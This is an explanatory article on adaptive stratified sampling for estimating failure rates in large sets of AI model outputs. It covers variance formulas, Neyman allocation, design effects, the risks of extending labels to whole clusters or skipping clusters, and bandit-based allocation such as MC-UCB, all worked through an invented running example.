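# Adaptive stratified sampling for auditing large populations with heterogeneous clusters

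## Estimating a failure rate from a sample

Adaptive stratified sampling is a method for estimating how common a property is in a large collection when each item takes a lot of effort to check. The auditor divides the collection into groups, checks a random sample from each, and uses the early results to plan later checks. Official statisticians have long used stratified sampling (dividing a population into groups and sampling from each) in surveys of households, farms and businesses. People who test machine-learning systems have a similar problem, since a system can produce far more material than anyone has time to read. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, applied stratified sampling to testing a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) when its owner can check only a small part of the test data.

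The population is the complete, listed set of items that an audit makes a claim about. A label is a trusted reviewer's verdict on one item, here either pass or fail, and the audit spends its budget on labels. The failure rate is the share of items in the population that the reviewer would fail if she read them all.

In the running example, which is invented, an assistant has produced 1,000,000 outputs and an auditor can pay for 1,000 labels. The outputs fall into four groups, A to D. The auditor knows the size of each group but not its failure rate.

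| Group | Outputs | Share of population | Failure rate | Failing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 70% | 0.5% | 3,500 |
| B | 200,000 | 20% | 4% | 8,000 |
| C | 80,000 | 8% | 20% | 16,000 |
| D | 20,000 | 2% | 50% | 10,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | 3.75% | 37,500 |

The audit is after the 3.75% in the last row.

### Simple random sampling

An auditor can generalize from a sample to the whole population only if the sample is selected at random. *Survey Methods and Practices* (2010), a Statistics Canada manual, requires random selection and a nonzero, calculable chance of selection for every unit. An auditor who reads whatever looks suspicious may find many failures but cannot estimate the population's failure rate from them.

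The simplest design that meets both conditions is simple random sampling, in which every possible set of *n* items has the same chance of selection. The auditor labels the *n* items and uses the share that fail, $\hat p$, to estimate the true failure rate *p*.

A different sample would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples. For an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average), it is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the true value. Statistics Canada gives the example of four households that spend 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars on video products. The six possible samples of two households have averages of 15, 20, 25, 25, 30 and 35 dollars. These average 25 dollars, the true average, so the estimate is unbiased. Their squared distances from 25 average 41.7,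 so the standard error is about 6.5 dollars.

Nobody can list every possible sample from a million outputs, but a formula gives the same quantity directly. For a population of *N* items, sampled without repeats,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S^2}{n},\qquad S^2=\frac{N}{N-1}\,p(1-p).$$

With *N* in the thousands or more, $S^2$ is practically $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the items fail and zero when all or none do. In the running example, the variance of the estimate is 0.0375 × 0.9625 / 1,000, so the standard error is 0.60 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 2.6% and 4.9%. In practice the auditor does not know *p*, so she uses her estimate in the formula.

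### Population size and number of labels

Population size enters the formula only through the factor $1-n/N$, called the finite population correction. For 1,000 labels out of a million, it is 0.999. If the assistant had produced 100 million outputs with the same failure rate, the standard error would still be 0.60 points. With only 10,000 outputs it would be 0.57, even though the auditor would be reading a tenth of them. A randomly chosen output has a 3.75% chance of failing whatever the population size, so each label provides nearly the same information in all three cases.

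Survey planners rely on the required sample size levelling off as the population grows. Statistics Canada calculates that estimating a rate of 50% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a simple random sample of 80 responses from a population of 100, 385 from 10,000, and 400 from either one million or ten million. The agency's web guide, *3.5 Estimation*, describes the effect of population size as minor for large populations.

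The number of labels matters much more, though with diminishing returns. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The auditor would need about 4,000 labels to reduce it from 0.60 points to 0.30.

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of labels used to compute it. A simple random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 outputs from group D, so the estimate of D's failure rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, however precise the estimate for the whole population is.

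### Stratified sampling

A stratum is a group of known size within which the audit draws its own random sample. The strata must not overlap, and together they must cover the population. In the running example the auditor makes each of the groups A to D a stratum. The stratum weight $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the population, so $W_A$ is 0.7 and $W_D$ is 0.02. If $\hat p_h$ is the share of failures among the $n_h$ labels in stratum *h*, the stratified estimate is

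$$\hat p_{\text{st}}=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

The weights correct for strata that the auditor has sampled at different rates. Suppose she labels 250 outputs from each stratum and counts the failures among all 1,000. The expected failure rate is about 18.6%, because D supplies a quarter of the labels but only a fiftieth of the outputs. Multiplying each stratum's rate by its weight and adding the results gives an expected rate of 3.75%. Statistics Canada gives a similar warning, using an example in which ten sampled farms represent a hundred. The average income is 51,600 dollars without the weights and 41,595 with them.

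The strata are sampled independently, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Leaving out the finite population correction, which is negligible here,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{st}})=\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The simplest way to divide the budget is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size: 700 for A, 200 for B, 80 for C and 20 for D. Then $n_h = W_h n$, and the variance reduces to

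$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)=\frac{0.00348+0.00768+0.01280+0.00500}{1{,}000}.$$

The standard error is the square root of that, 0.54 percentage points, against 0.60 for the simple random sample.

The gain comes from removing one kind of luck. In a simple random sample the number of outputs from D is itself a matter of chance. It averages 20 but ranges in most samples from about 11 to 29, and since half the outputs in D fail, a draw with many of them pushes the whole estimate up. Proportional allocation fixes the number at 20. In symbols, the variance falls by

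$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2,$$

which depends only on how far the strata differ from the overall rate. C and D together account for about nine tenths of the reduction in the running example. B, at 4%, is so close to the overall 3.75% that it contributes almost nothing.

*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) repeats a textbook theorem that proportional stratified sampling always has a smaller variance than simple random sampling, ignoring the finite population correction. "Never larger" would be more exact, since the variances are equal when all strata have the same failure rate. Statistics Canada lists as a drawback of stratification that it can do worse than simple random sampling when the strata are unrelated to the property under study. The two statements are compatible because the theorem covers only proportional allocation. If every stratum in the running example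 failed at 3.75% and the auditor still gave each one 250 labels, her standard error would be 0.88 points, because half her labels would go to C and D, which together hold only a tenth of the population.

Reducing the standard error from 0.60 to 0.54 lowers the variance by about 20%, a useful but modest gain that a simple random sample would need roughly 1,250 labels to match. Kumar and Raj report reductions of over 65% in several of their tests, with strata built from the classifier's own scores and, in some designs, unequal allocation. Most of the variance in the running example is within the strata, where proportional allocation cannot reduce it. Neyman allocation, which favours strata that are large or internally mixed, can do better. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends it when the standard deviations within strata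 are known and differ substantially.

The auditor must also estimate the standard error from her labels, which is harder when strata are small. Stratum A has about a 3% chance of showing no failures in 700 labels. The usual formula would then estimate A's share of the variance as zero, when its true share is 12%. *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems* (2021) notes that the sample standard deviation is unbiased only in the limit of large samples, even though its square, the sample variance, is unbiased at any sample size. Error estimates for optimal allocation use the standard deviation, so they are less reliable where a stratum has few labels.

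In audits of model outputs, a cluster is a group of similar items, found by topic, source or automatic grouping, and it can serve as a stratum. Survey statisticians use "cluster sampling" for a different design, in which they pick a few whole groups at random and question everyone in them. Statistics Canada gives the example of interviewing all 400 residents of one city block instead of 400 people from across the city. This design usually loses precision because neighbours tend to be alike, while stratified sampling, which takes some items from every group, usually gains it.

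### What an auditor can adapt

So far, the auditor has fixed the whole plan before collecting any labels. But labels usually arrive in batches, and the auditor can use the early ones to adjust how many labels each stratum gets, where the strata boundaries lie, or when the audit stops. An audit can adapt one of these while holding the others fixed.

Changing the allocation moves labels between strata without changing the strata themselves. In a simple version described by Kumar and Raj, the auditor labels the same small number of items in every stratum as a pilot, estimates each stratum's variance from those labels, and uses the estimates to divide the remaining budget. With a pilot of 50 labels per stratum, the auditor in the running example would see about 25 failures in D and most likely none in A. A pilot that is too small gives poor variance estimates, which may send labels to the wrong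 strata, while one that is too large leaves little of the budget to reallocate.

Changing the boundaries between strata changes their weights and failure rates, but the overall failure rate stays at 3.75%. For example, the auditor might split D in two after finding that nearly all its failures involve one kind of request, or merge A and B because she sees no use in keeping them apart. To know the new weights, she must be able to assign every one of the million outputs to a new stratum, including those nobody has read.

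Adapting the stopping point makes the total number of labels depend on the results. An auditor might stop once her margin of error is narrow enough, or once she has convincing evidence that the failure rate exceeds some limit. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* guidance allows survey offices to release further waves of a sample as needed, based on the sample achieved in each stratum. That rule depends on how many people have responded, not on their answers. An auditor who checks the failure count after each batch and stops when she likes the result takes a greater risk, because the formulas above assume a number of labels fixed in advance. Adapting allocation or boundaries can also bias the estimate if the final calculation includes the labels used to shape the plan without correcting for that use.

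### Post-stratification

Post-stratification also uses groups, but only after the sample is complete. Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu, in *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification*, define strata by two properties: the statistician knows how many units each stratum contains, and she can tell which stratum a unit belongs to before sampling, so she can set a sample size for each. Post-strata lack the second property, because she learns which group a unit belongs to only after drawing it.

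Statistics Canada illustrates the procedure with a survey of smoking in a company of 78 employees. Fifteen people respond, 3 men and 12 women, of whom 1 man and 7 women smoke. The unweighted estimate of the share of smokers is therefore 53%. The agency then learns that the company employs 42 men and 36 women. Weighting the smoking rate for each sex by its number of employees gives an estimate of 45%.

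The same correction works for the assistant's outputs. Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 happens to contain 708 outputs from A with 4 failures, 200 from B with 8, 80 from C with 16, and only 12 from D with 6. The raw failure rate is 3.4%, and weighting by the true sizes of the groups raises it to 3.8%. With a sample this large, the standard error of the post-stratified estimate is about 0.54 percentage points, almost the same as under proportional allocation.

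Statistics Canada still advises stratifying at the design stage whenever possible. Adaptive stratification influences which outputs the reviewer reads next, whereas post-stratification only reweights the labels the auditor has already collected. If 12 of those labels came from D, she has to judge its 20,000 outputs from those 12.

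## What homogeneity within a cluster does and does not justify

Stratified sampling gains precision when the items in each stratum are alike. An auditor might also label a few items in a cluster and assume that the rest would get the same verdict, but whether that is justified depends on what "alike" means. Homogeneity is how alike a group's items are in the property under audit, and it can be measured exactly for pass-or-fail verdicts.

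### Variance within groups and between them

The variance of the verdicts over a whole population is $p(1-p)$. Any grouping divides it into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)+\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2 .$$

The first sum is the variance within groups and the second is the variance between them. When both sums are expanded, $\sum_h W_h p_h^2$ appears in each with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves $p-p^2$. In the running example, the total variance of 0.0361 consists of 0.0290 within groups A to D and 0.0071 between them.

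The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and here it is 0.20. It equals 1 when every group passes or fails as a whole, and 0 when all groups have the same failure rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio to measure how alike a classifier's results are on texts by the same person.

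The variance within a group, $p_h(1-p_h)$, depends only on the failure rate, so a group is homogeneous only if nearly all of its outputs pass or nearly all fail. Two outputs drawn at random from A get the same verdict 99% of the time, compared with 68% for C and 50% for D. Since 50% is the lowest possible figure in a large group, D is as mixed as a group can be, even if all its outputs are about one subject.

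The fraction ρ is also the share of the variance that proportional allocation removes from the estimate, hence the auditor's gain of about 20%.

### Whole groups and the design effect

Homogeneity within groups makes stratified sampling more precise but cluster sampling less precise. In cluster sampling, an auditor who reads every item in a few groups knows exactly what those groups contain, so all her error comes from which groups she picked, and it grows with the variance between groups. Stat Trek's *Cluster Sampling*, an online statistics lesson, therefore recommends strata with similar members and clusters with varied members.

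Suppose the assistant's million outputs come from 50,000 conversations of 20 outputs each, and the auditor spends her 1,000 labels on 50 whole conversations. Let ρ now be the correlation between the verdicts on two different outputs from the same conversation. If one verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of *m* verdicts from one conversation has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, because each verdict is correlated with the *m* − 1 others. Independent verdicts would give only $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is the design effect, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

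$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With 20 outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 labels are worth about 149 independent ones, and the standard error rises by the square root of 6.7, from 0.60 to about 1.56 percentage points. (In very large groups this ρ is the same as the between-group share of the variance. In groups of 20 the share is slightly higher, 0.335 here, because the failure rates of small groups also differ by chance.)

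*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people in their answers, reports a similar case. With 20 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, its design effect is 5.90, so 2,400 outputs carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The same correlation made comparisons between models more precise, because every model answered every prompt and the differences between prompts cancelled out.

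*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment for tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. The whole set of questions on a passage counts as one observation if their scores are perfectly correlated, and no adjustment is needed if the scores are uncorrelated.

The loss of precision comes from sampling whole conversations. An auditor who draws 1,000 outputs at random from the full list avoids it, however alike the outputs within a conversation are. She may still prefer to read several outputs from each conversation, since a reviewer who has already read the conversation can judge another output from it quickly. At a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, two outputs from each of 500 conversations give about the same precision as 769 independent labels, and five from each of 200 give about the same precision as 455.

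### What the labels alone imply

Before asking what homogeneity can add, it helps to know how little the labels establish without it and without random selection. If *f* of the *n* labelled items fail, the unlabelled items could all pass or all fail, so

$$\frac{f}{N}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{f+(N-n)}{N}.$$

If an auditor labels 1,000 of a million outputs and finds 37 failures, the failure rate across all the outputs lies between 0.004% and 99.904%. The interval is 99.9 percentage points wide because 99.9% of the outputs are unlabelled. To narrow it to 10 percentage points by reading alone, the auditor would have to label 900,000 outputs.

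These bounds are well known in work on missing data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid without further information. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the survey statistician William Cochran used the idea in the 1950s but dropped it because the results were so conservative. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends reporting such bounds anyway, because they show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from assumptions. Stronger assumptions give narrower but, in his view, less credible answers.

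Random selection narrows the interval without any assumption about the outputs. If the auditor drew her 1,000 at random, 37 failures give a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 4.9%, with a known chance that the interval misses the true failure rate. Manski suggests that an ideal randomized experiment is perhaps the only setting where researchers agree that missing outcomes do not differ systematically from observed ones. The auditor is in the same position if she samples at random, because she knows that chance alone decided which outputs went unread.

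### Improving precision

The safest use of homogeneity is to form strata from groups whose members seem alike and sample every stratum at random. If the groups turn out to be mixed, the estimate is still unbiased, because each random sample estimates its stratum's failure rate whatever the mixture. Under proportional allocation, stratifying at worst leaves precision unchanged.

A mistaken belief that a cluster is uniform does more harm if the auditor also uses it to allocate labels. Suppose she is convinced that D is uniform and gives it 2 labels instead of 20, moving the other 18 to A. Her standard error rises from 0.54 to about 0.86 percentage points. The estimate remains unbiased, but she may not notice the loss of precision, because half the time the two labels from D agree and the usual formula estimates D's contribution to the variance as zero. Her stated margin of error is then much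 too narrow.

### Extending labels to a whole cluster

An auditor takes a greater risk if she labels a few items in a cluster and gives the rest the same label. Her conclusion then depends on the cluster being homogeneous. Any exceptions among the remaining items get the wrong label, and random sampling within the cluster does not correct those errors.

*Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to answer yes-or-no questions about large collections of text. The method first groups the texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A language model then labels a random sample from each cluster, usually 101 texts. The whole cluster gets "yes" if at least 85% of the sample is "yes", and "no" if at most 15% is. The method regroups the remaining clusters and samples them again. After a few rounds,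 the model labels every text in any cluster that is still mixed.

On 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive, the method needed only 404 labels to decide which reviews were positive. It was right about 93% of the time, against 95% when the model read every review. It did much worse when the property was rare. Hou and colleagues also tested it on 9,378 personal profiles, about 3.3% of which contained a link to social media. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true, was 0.06, against 0.63 when the model read every profile. Accuracy was almost the same as for reading every profile, at 96.7%, but answering "no" for every profile would have been about as accurate. Lowering the 15% threshold to 1% raised the F1 score to 0.58, but the model then had to read about half the profiles individually.

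The method guarantees, with high probability, that the share of wrong labels in a cluster is at most 15% plus a tolerance that the user chooses. That much error may be acceptable for a question that splits a collection in half, but an audit looking for a failure rate of 3.75% could miss every failure and still be within the limit.

The running example shows the same problem. Under the 15% rule, the auditor would almost certainly mark all of A and B as passing, since they fail at 0.5% and 4%. Even if she then read all 100,000 outputs in C and D, she would count 26,000 failures and report a rate of 2.6% instead of 3.75%. Nearly 99% of her labels would be correct, but she would have missed 11,500 failures, almost a third of the total.

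Dropping the extension step would have avoided the error. The 404 random labels in the profile experiment give a stratified estimate of how common such links are, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if the four clusters were equal in size. Extending labels is useful for deciding what to do with each item, but it adds no information about the overall rate.

An auditor is more tempted to extend a label to a whole cluster when every output in her sample has that label. Suppose a cluster in A contains 100,000 similar-looking answers to one routine request, and 100 of them fail. A random sample of 300 contains no failures about 74% of the time, since $0.999^{300}\approx 0.74$. After seeing such a sample, the auditor would probably conclude that the cluster is uniform. By the variance measure she would be nearly right, because two random outputs from the cluster agree 99.8% of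 the time. But if she labels the whole cluster as passing, she mislabels the 100 outputs that fail.

If she uses the 300 labels only for estimation, her estimate for the cluster is 0% about 74% of the time, 0.33% about 22% of the time, and higher otherwise. The estimate is usually too low, but it is unbiased because these values average out to the true 0.1%. A properly computed margin of error would allow for a failure rate of up to about 1%.

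The clean sample is also weak evidence that the cluster has no failures. An auditor who began by thinking "no failures" and "100 failures" equally likely should raise her probability for "no failures" only from 50% to about 57%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar calculation for safety tests of AI models. Finding no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates, and a clean result is even weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

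### Skipping a cluster

Skipping a cluster means labeling none of its items, usually because earlier audits or a quick look suggest that it is fine. Official statisticians use a similar method called cut-off sampling. Business surveys often leave out small firms because their data are hard to get and keeping a full list of them costs more than the extra accuracy is worth. Statistics Canada does this in its monthly survey of manufacturing. Elisson and Elvers (2001), in *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation*, point out that assumptions must then replace data for the excluded part. Guadarrama, Molina and Tillé (2020), in *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling*, warn that simple estimates may be severely biased if the excluded units differ from the sampled ones.

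Statisticians typically use cut-off sampling, which leaves out small units, when a few large units account for most of a total. For example, leaving out thousands of small manufacturers may barely change an estimate of national sales. But each output in an audit counts once, so a group with 70% of the outputs could in principle hold most of the failures.

In the running example, A is the obvious group to skip. If the auditor counts it as having no failures and divides her 1,000 labels proportionally among B, C and D, her estimate centres on 3.4% and its standard error falls to 0.28 points. A 95% interval around 3.4% still includes the true rate of 3.75%. With 10,000 labels, however, the interval would typically run from about 3.2% to 3.6% and miss the true rate. Skipping A creates what Manski calls an identification problem, which, unlike sampling error, remains however large the sample gets.

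Without any assumption about A, the population's failure rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 73.4%, even if the auditor knew the rates of the other groups exactly. Reliable outside evidence that A fails at most 1% of the time would narrow this to between 3.4% and 4.1%. Skipping D instead would leave a range of 2.75% to 4.75%, because D is small. If the auditor uses 100 labels on a random sample from A and divides the other 900 among B, C and D, the estimate is unbiased again, with a standard error of about 0.57 percentage points.

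### The case for assuming homogeneity

An auditor who extends labels or skips clusters assumes that similar outputs tend to get the same verdict and that her grouping captures the similarity that matters. She also assumes that a sample can confirm that a particular cluster is uniform, and that any remaining exceptions are too few to matter. Each of these assumptions is partly true.

Hou and colleagues found direct evidence that similar texts tend to get the same label. They compared pairs of texts on six questions in two collections, and on every question the chance that two texts had the same label fell as the distance between their embeddings grew, steeply on some questions and gradually on others. But high agreement means little when failures are rare. In the running example, two outputs drawn at random from the whole million agree 93% of the time because most outputs pass. To locate failures,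 the auditor needs to know whether the outputs most similar to a failure also fail.

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examines whether failures cluster when language models answer questions about mental health. For 61 of 134 inquiries that led to false statements, the researchers found at least one very similar inquiry that did not. For the other 73 they found none, perhaps because nearly all similar inquiries fail or because they had few to compare. The results give some support to the idea that failures cluster, but almost half of the failures had a close neighbour with a different outcome.

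Whether the items in a cluster are alike in the way that matters depends on the property being audited. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so two answers about the same medicine can have nearly identical embeddings even if one has a misplaced decimal point in the dose. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) tested Hou and colleagues' clustering method and a competing method of their own with 20 questions on each of three collections of 10,000 documents. The clustering method was the fastest on easy questions. When the answer depended on particular words, many clusters were mixed and the method had to send a large number of documents to the language model.

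Grouping test items by which models fail on them can produce quite different clusters from grouping them by text. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) did both with 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks, using results from 18 models. When he grouped the tasks by text alone, 40% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. When he relied mainly on the pattern of failures, about 87% did, and some clusters combined science questions with mathematics problems. Part of this mixing may be artificial, because twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which may make tasks from those benchmarks look more alike than they are. Even so, an auditor who groups by topic should not assume that failures follow topics. Strata built from an automatic judge's scores are one alternative.

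One failure disproves the claim that every item in a cluster passes, but the auditor can prove that claim only by reading every item. Labels alone also cannot reveal hidden subgroups. If 20% of a random sample from C fails, the failures may be spread evenly through C or may all come from one kind of request. To find out, the auditor has to divide the labelled outputs by some other feature, such as language or length, and compare the failure rates.

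Such a comparison needs few labels to reveal large differences. Suppose C consists of two equal halves, one with no failures and the other failing at 40%. Fifty labels from each half would show no failures in the first and about 20 in the second. If the halves instead fail at 15% and 25%, the expected counts are 7.5 and 12.5. That gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the auditor would often miss it or attribute it to chance. Failing to find a difference is therefore poor evidence of homogeneity unless the sample was large enough to detect one. The auditor can respond by splitting the cluster or by partial pooling, which combines each group's own rate with the rate of similar groups.

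Whether the remaining exceptions matter depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The 100 failures in the cluster of 100,000 add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate of a million outputs, but they matter a great deal if she wants to say that the assistant never makes a certain dangerous mistake. Small exceptions also add up when she judges many clusters separately. If a population has ten such clusters and she labels 300 outputs from each, she would find no failures in about seven of them. Declaring those seven free of failures would overlook about 700 of the 1,000 failures in the population. If she analysed all 3,000 labels together, she would expect to see three failures, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%.

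## Moving labels to the strata where they help most

Proportional allocation gives group A 700 of the 1,000 labels because A holds 70% of the outputs. But A accounts for only 12% of the variance of the estimate, while C, with 80 labels, accounts for 44%. Moving labels from A to C would make the estimate more precise without changing the strata or the budget.

### Neyman allocation

Let $\sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ be the standard deviation of the verdicts in stratum *h*. If the stratum already has $n_h$ labels, one more lowers the variance of the overall estimate by

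$$\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}-\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h+1}=\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)},$$

which is roughly the square of $W_h\sigma_h/n_h$. While this ratio is higher in one stratum than in another, the auditor gains by moving a label to the stratum where it is higher. She stops gaining when the ratio is the same everywhere, which happens when

$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\sigma_j}.$$

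This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Jourdain and Etoré (2014), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, give a short proof that no other division of the budget does better. If $q_h=n_h/n$ is the share of the labels that go to stratum *h*, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{st}})=\frac1n\sum_h q_h\left(\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{q_h}\right)^2\;\ge\;\frac1n\Big(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\Big)^2,$$

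because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The two sides are equal only when $W_h\sigma_h/q_h$ is the same in every stratum.

| Stratum | Weight | Standard deviation | Product | Proportional labels | Neyman labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.071 | 0.0494 | 700 | 378 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.0392 | 200 | 300 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.400 | 0.0320 | 80 | 245 |
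| D | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.0100 | 20 | 77 |

The products add up to 0.1306, so the variance is 0.1306² / 1,000 and the standard error is 0.41 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 2.1 times as many labels to match this standard error, and proportional allocation about 1.7 times as many.

Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, show that Neyman allocation lowers the variance, compared with proportional allocation, by

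$$\frac1n\sum_h W_h(\sigma_h-\bar\sigma)^2,\qquad \bar\sigma=\sum_h W_h\sigma_h .$$

The gain therefore depends on how much the standard deviations differ between strata. When failure rates are between 20% and 80%, the standard deviations are all between 0.4 and 0.5, so moving labels helps little if the system fails often. They differ much more when failure rates are low. For example, the standard deviation in B is nearly three times that in A, although both groups pass at least 96% of the time.

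The auditor does not need to hit the optimum exactly. If she rounds the allocation to 400, 300, 200 and 100, her standard error rises by less than 1%. Even 250 labels per stratum would give a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.54 under proportional allocation. She can therefore use rough estimates of the standard deviations, provided none is far too low.

Neyman allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall failure rate. An auditor who wants to estimate each group's rate equally precisely should allocate labels in proportion to the variance $\sigma_h^2$ and ignore the weights, which gives A only 11 labels and D 551. Each group's rate would then have a standard error of about 2.1 points, but the standard error of the overall rate would rise to 1.6 points.

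### Unequal labelling costs

Some outputs take longer to review than others. If a label in stratum *h* costs $c_h$, the auditor should compare the reduction in variance per unit of cost, which is roughly $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/(c_h n_h^2)$. Making this equal across strata gives

$$n_h\;\propto\;\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}} .$$

Because of the square root, a stratum whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many of them, not a quarter.

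Suppose the outputs in C and D are long technical answers that take an hour each to review, while those in A and B take 15 minutes, and the auditor has 250 hours. The formula gives about 286, 227, 93 and 29 labels to A, B, C and D, with a standard error of 0.55 points. If she kept the proportions for equal review times, she would have time for only about 509 labels, and the standard error would be 0.58 points.

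The auditor may not know the costs in advance either. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) studies a related problem in which the time needed for each observation can be random. Its methods choose among several ways of estimating the same quantity, so they can settle on the most efficient one. An auditor cannot settle on a single stratum, because each covers a different part of the population, but she can record review times during a pilot and use the averages as costs.

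### Early adaptive surveys of fish

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates the audit is meant to estimate. Biologists who count fish by trawling have long had the same problem, because each haul is expensive and catches vary widely from place to place. Gavaris and Smith (1987), in *Effect of Allocation and Stratification Strategies on Precision of Survey Abundance Estimates*, found that stratified surveys of Atlantic cod off eastern Canada were less precise than simple random surveys would have been, mainly because of how the hauls were divided among strata. They used data from earlier years to design alternatives.

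A survey team can also use early results to decide where to sample next. *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management* (Brown, Salehi and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-phase design that R. I. C. C. Francis proposed for trawl surveys in 1984. In the first phase, the team uses existing information to allocate more hauls to the strata it expects to be variable. It then estimates the variance in each stratum from the catches. In the second phase, it assigns the remaining hauls one at a time, each to the stratum where one more haul would most reduce the estimated variance of the total. This is the same marginal calculation that leads to Neyman allocation, with estimates in place of the true standard deviations.

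For some populations, Francis preferred to use the square of a stratum's average catch instead of its variance. That works well if the standard deviation rises in proportion to the average. With pass-or-fail verdicts, however, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate when failures are rare, so the squared average greatly understates the variance in strata with few failures. In the running example, this rule would allocate labels in proportion to the number of failures in each group, giving A only 93. The standard error would be 0.60 points, the same as for a simple random sample.

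The final estimate in Francis's design combines the catches from both phases, and Brown and colleagues note that this causes a small bias. They also pass on advice, from work on a related design, to keep the first phase small so that more effort is left to reallocate. The advice suits surveys of animals that live in dense groups, because a team that finds a group can then concentrate there. It is riskier when a stratum has a few scattered failures, because a small first phase would probably miss them.

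### Updating the allocation in steps

An auditor who reallocates only once relies heavily on the pilot. She can reduce that dependence by updating her estimates after each batch. In the algorithm of Jourdain and Etoré, each step has four parts:

1. Estimate the standard deviation in every stratum from all the labels so far. In the first step, when there are none, treat the standard deviations as equal.
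2. Reserve one new label for each stratum.
3. Divide the rest of the batch among the strata according to the estimates.
4. Collect the labels and recalculate the stratified estimate.

They propose two rules for the third part. Rule (a) divides each new batch among the strata in the estimated Neyman proportions. Rule (b) accounts for the labels each stratum already has and chooses the additions that minimize the estimated variance at the end of the step.

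Suppose the auditor has labelled 50 outputs in each group, has estimated the standard deviations correctly, and now has 300 more labels to assign. D should have about 38 of the 500 total labels, but it already has 50. Rule (a) still gives D another 24, while rule (b) gives it only the one reserved label and assigns 134 to A, 96 to B and 69 to C. In a simulation with ten strata, Jourdain and Etoré found that rule (b) reached the optimal proportions faster.

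They prove that, under either rule, the variance of the estimate approaches the Neyman minimum as the number of labels grows, provided the batches get larger on average. The gain depends on the problem. In their simplest test, the adaptive method reduced the product of variance and computing time by only about 17% compared with proportional allocation. When they priced put options (contracts that pay out if the price of an asset falls), the method often divided the variance by about 100. An auditor would care less about computing time, because reading an output takes far longer than recalculating an allocation.

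### MC-UCB

An auditor cannot judge how well a method works with 1,000 labels from a result about very large samples. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo*, Carpentier and Munos treat allocation as a bandit problem, in which one chooses repeatedly among options while still learning about them. In an audit, each stratum is an option, and the auditor has to divide her labels between learning the strata's standard deviations and using what she has learned.

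Their method is MC-UCB, short for Monte Carlo Upper Confidence Bound. It starts with two labels in each stratum. After that, every label goes to the stratum with the largest value of

$$B_h=\frac{W_h}{n_h}\left(\hat\sigma_h+\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{n_h}}\right).$$

Here $W_h$ is the stratum weight, $n_h$ is the number of labels the stratum has so far, and $\hat\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation estimated from them. The term $2\beta/\sqrt{n_h}$ allows for the chance that this estimate is too low, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. The sum in brackets is an upper confidence bound, which the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed. Multiplying this bound by $W_h/n_h$ gives the ratio that Neyman allocation equalizes, but with the bound in place of the true standard deviation.

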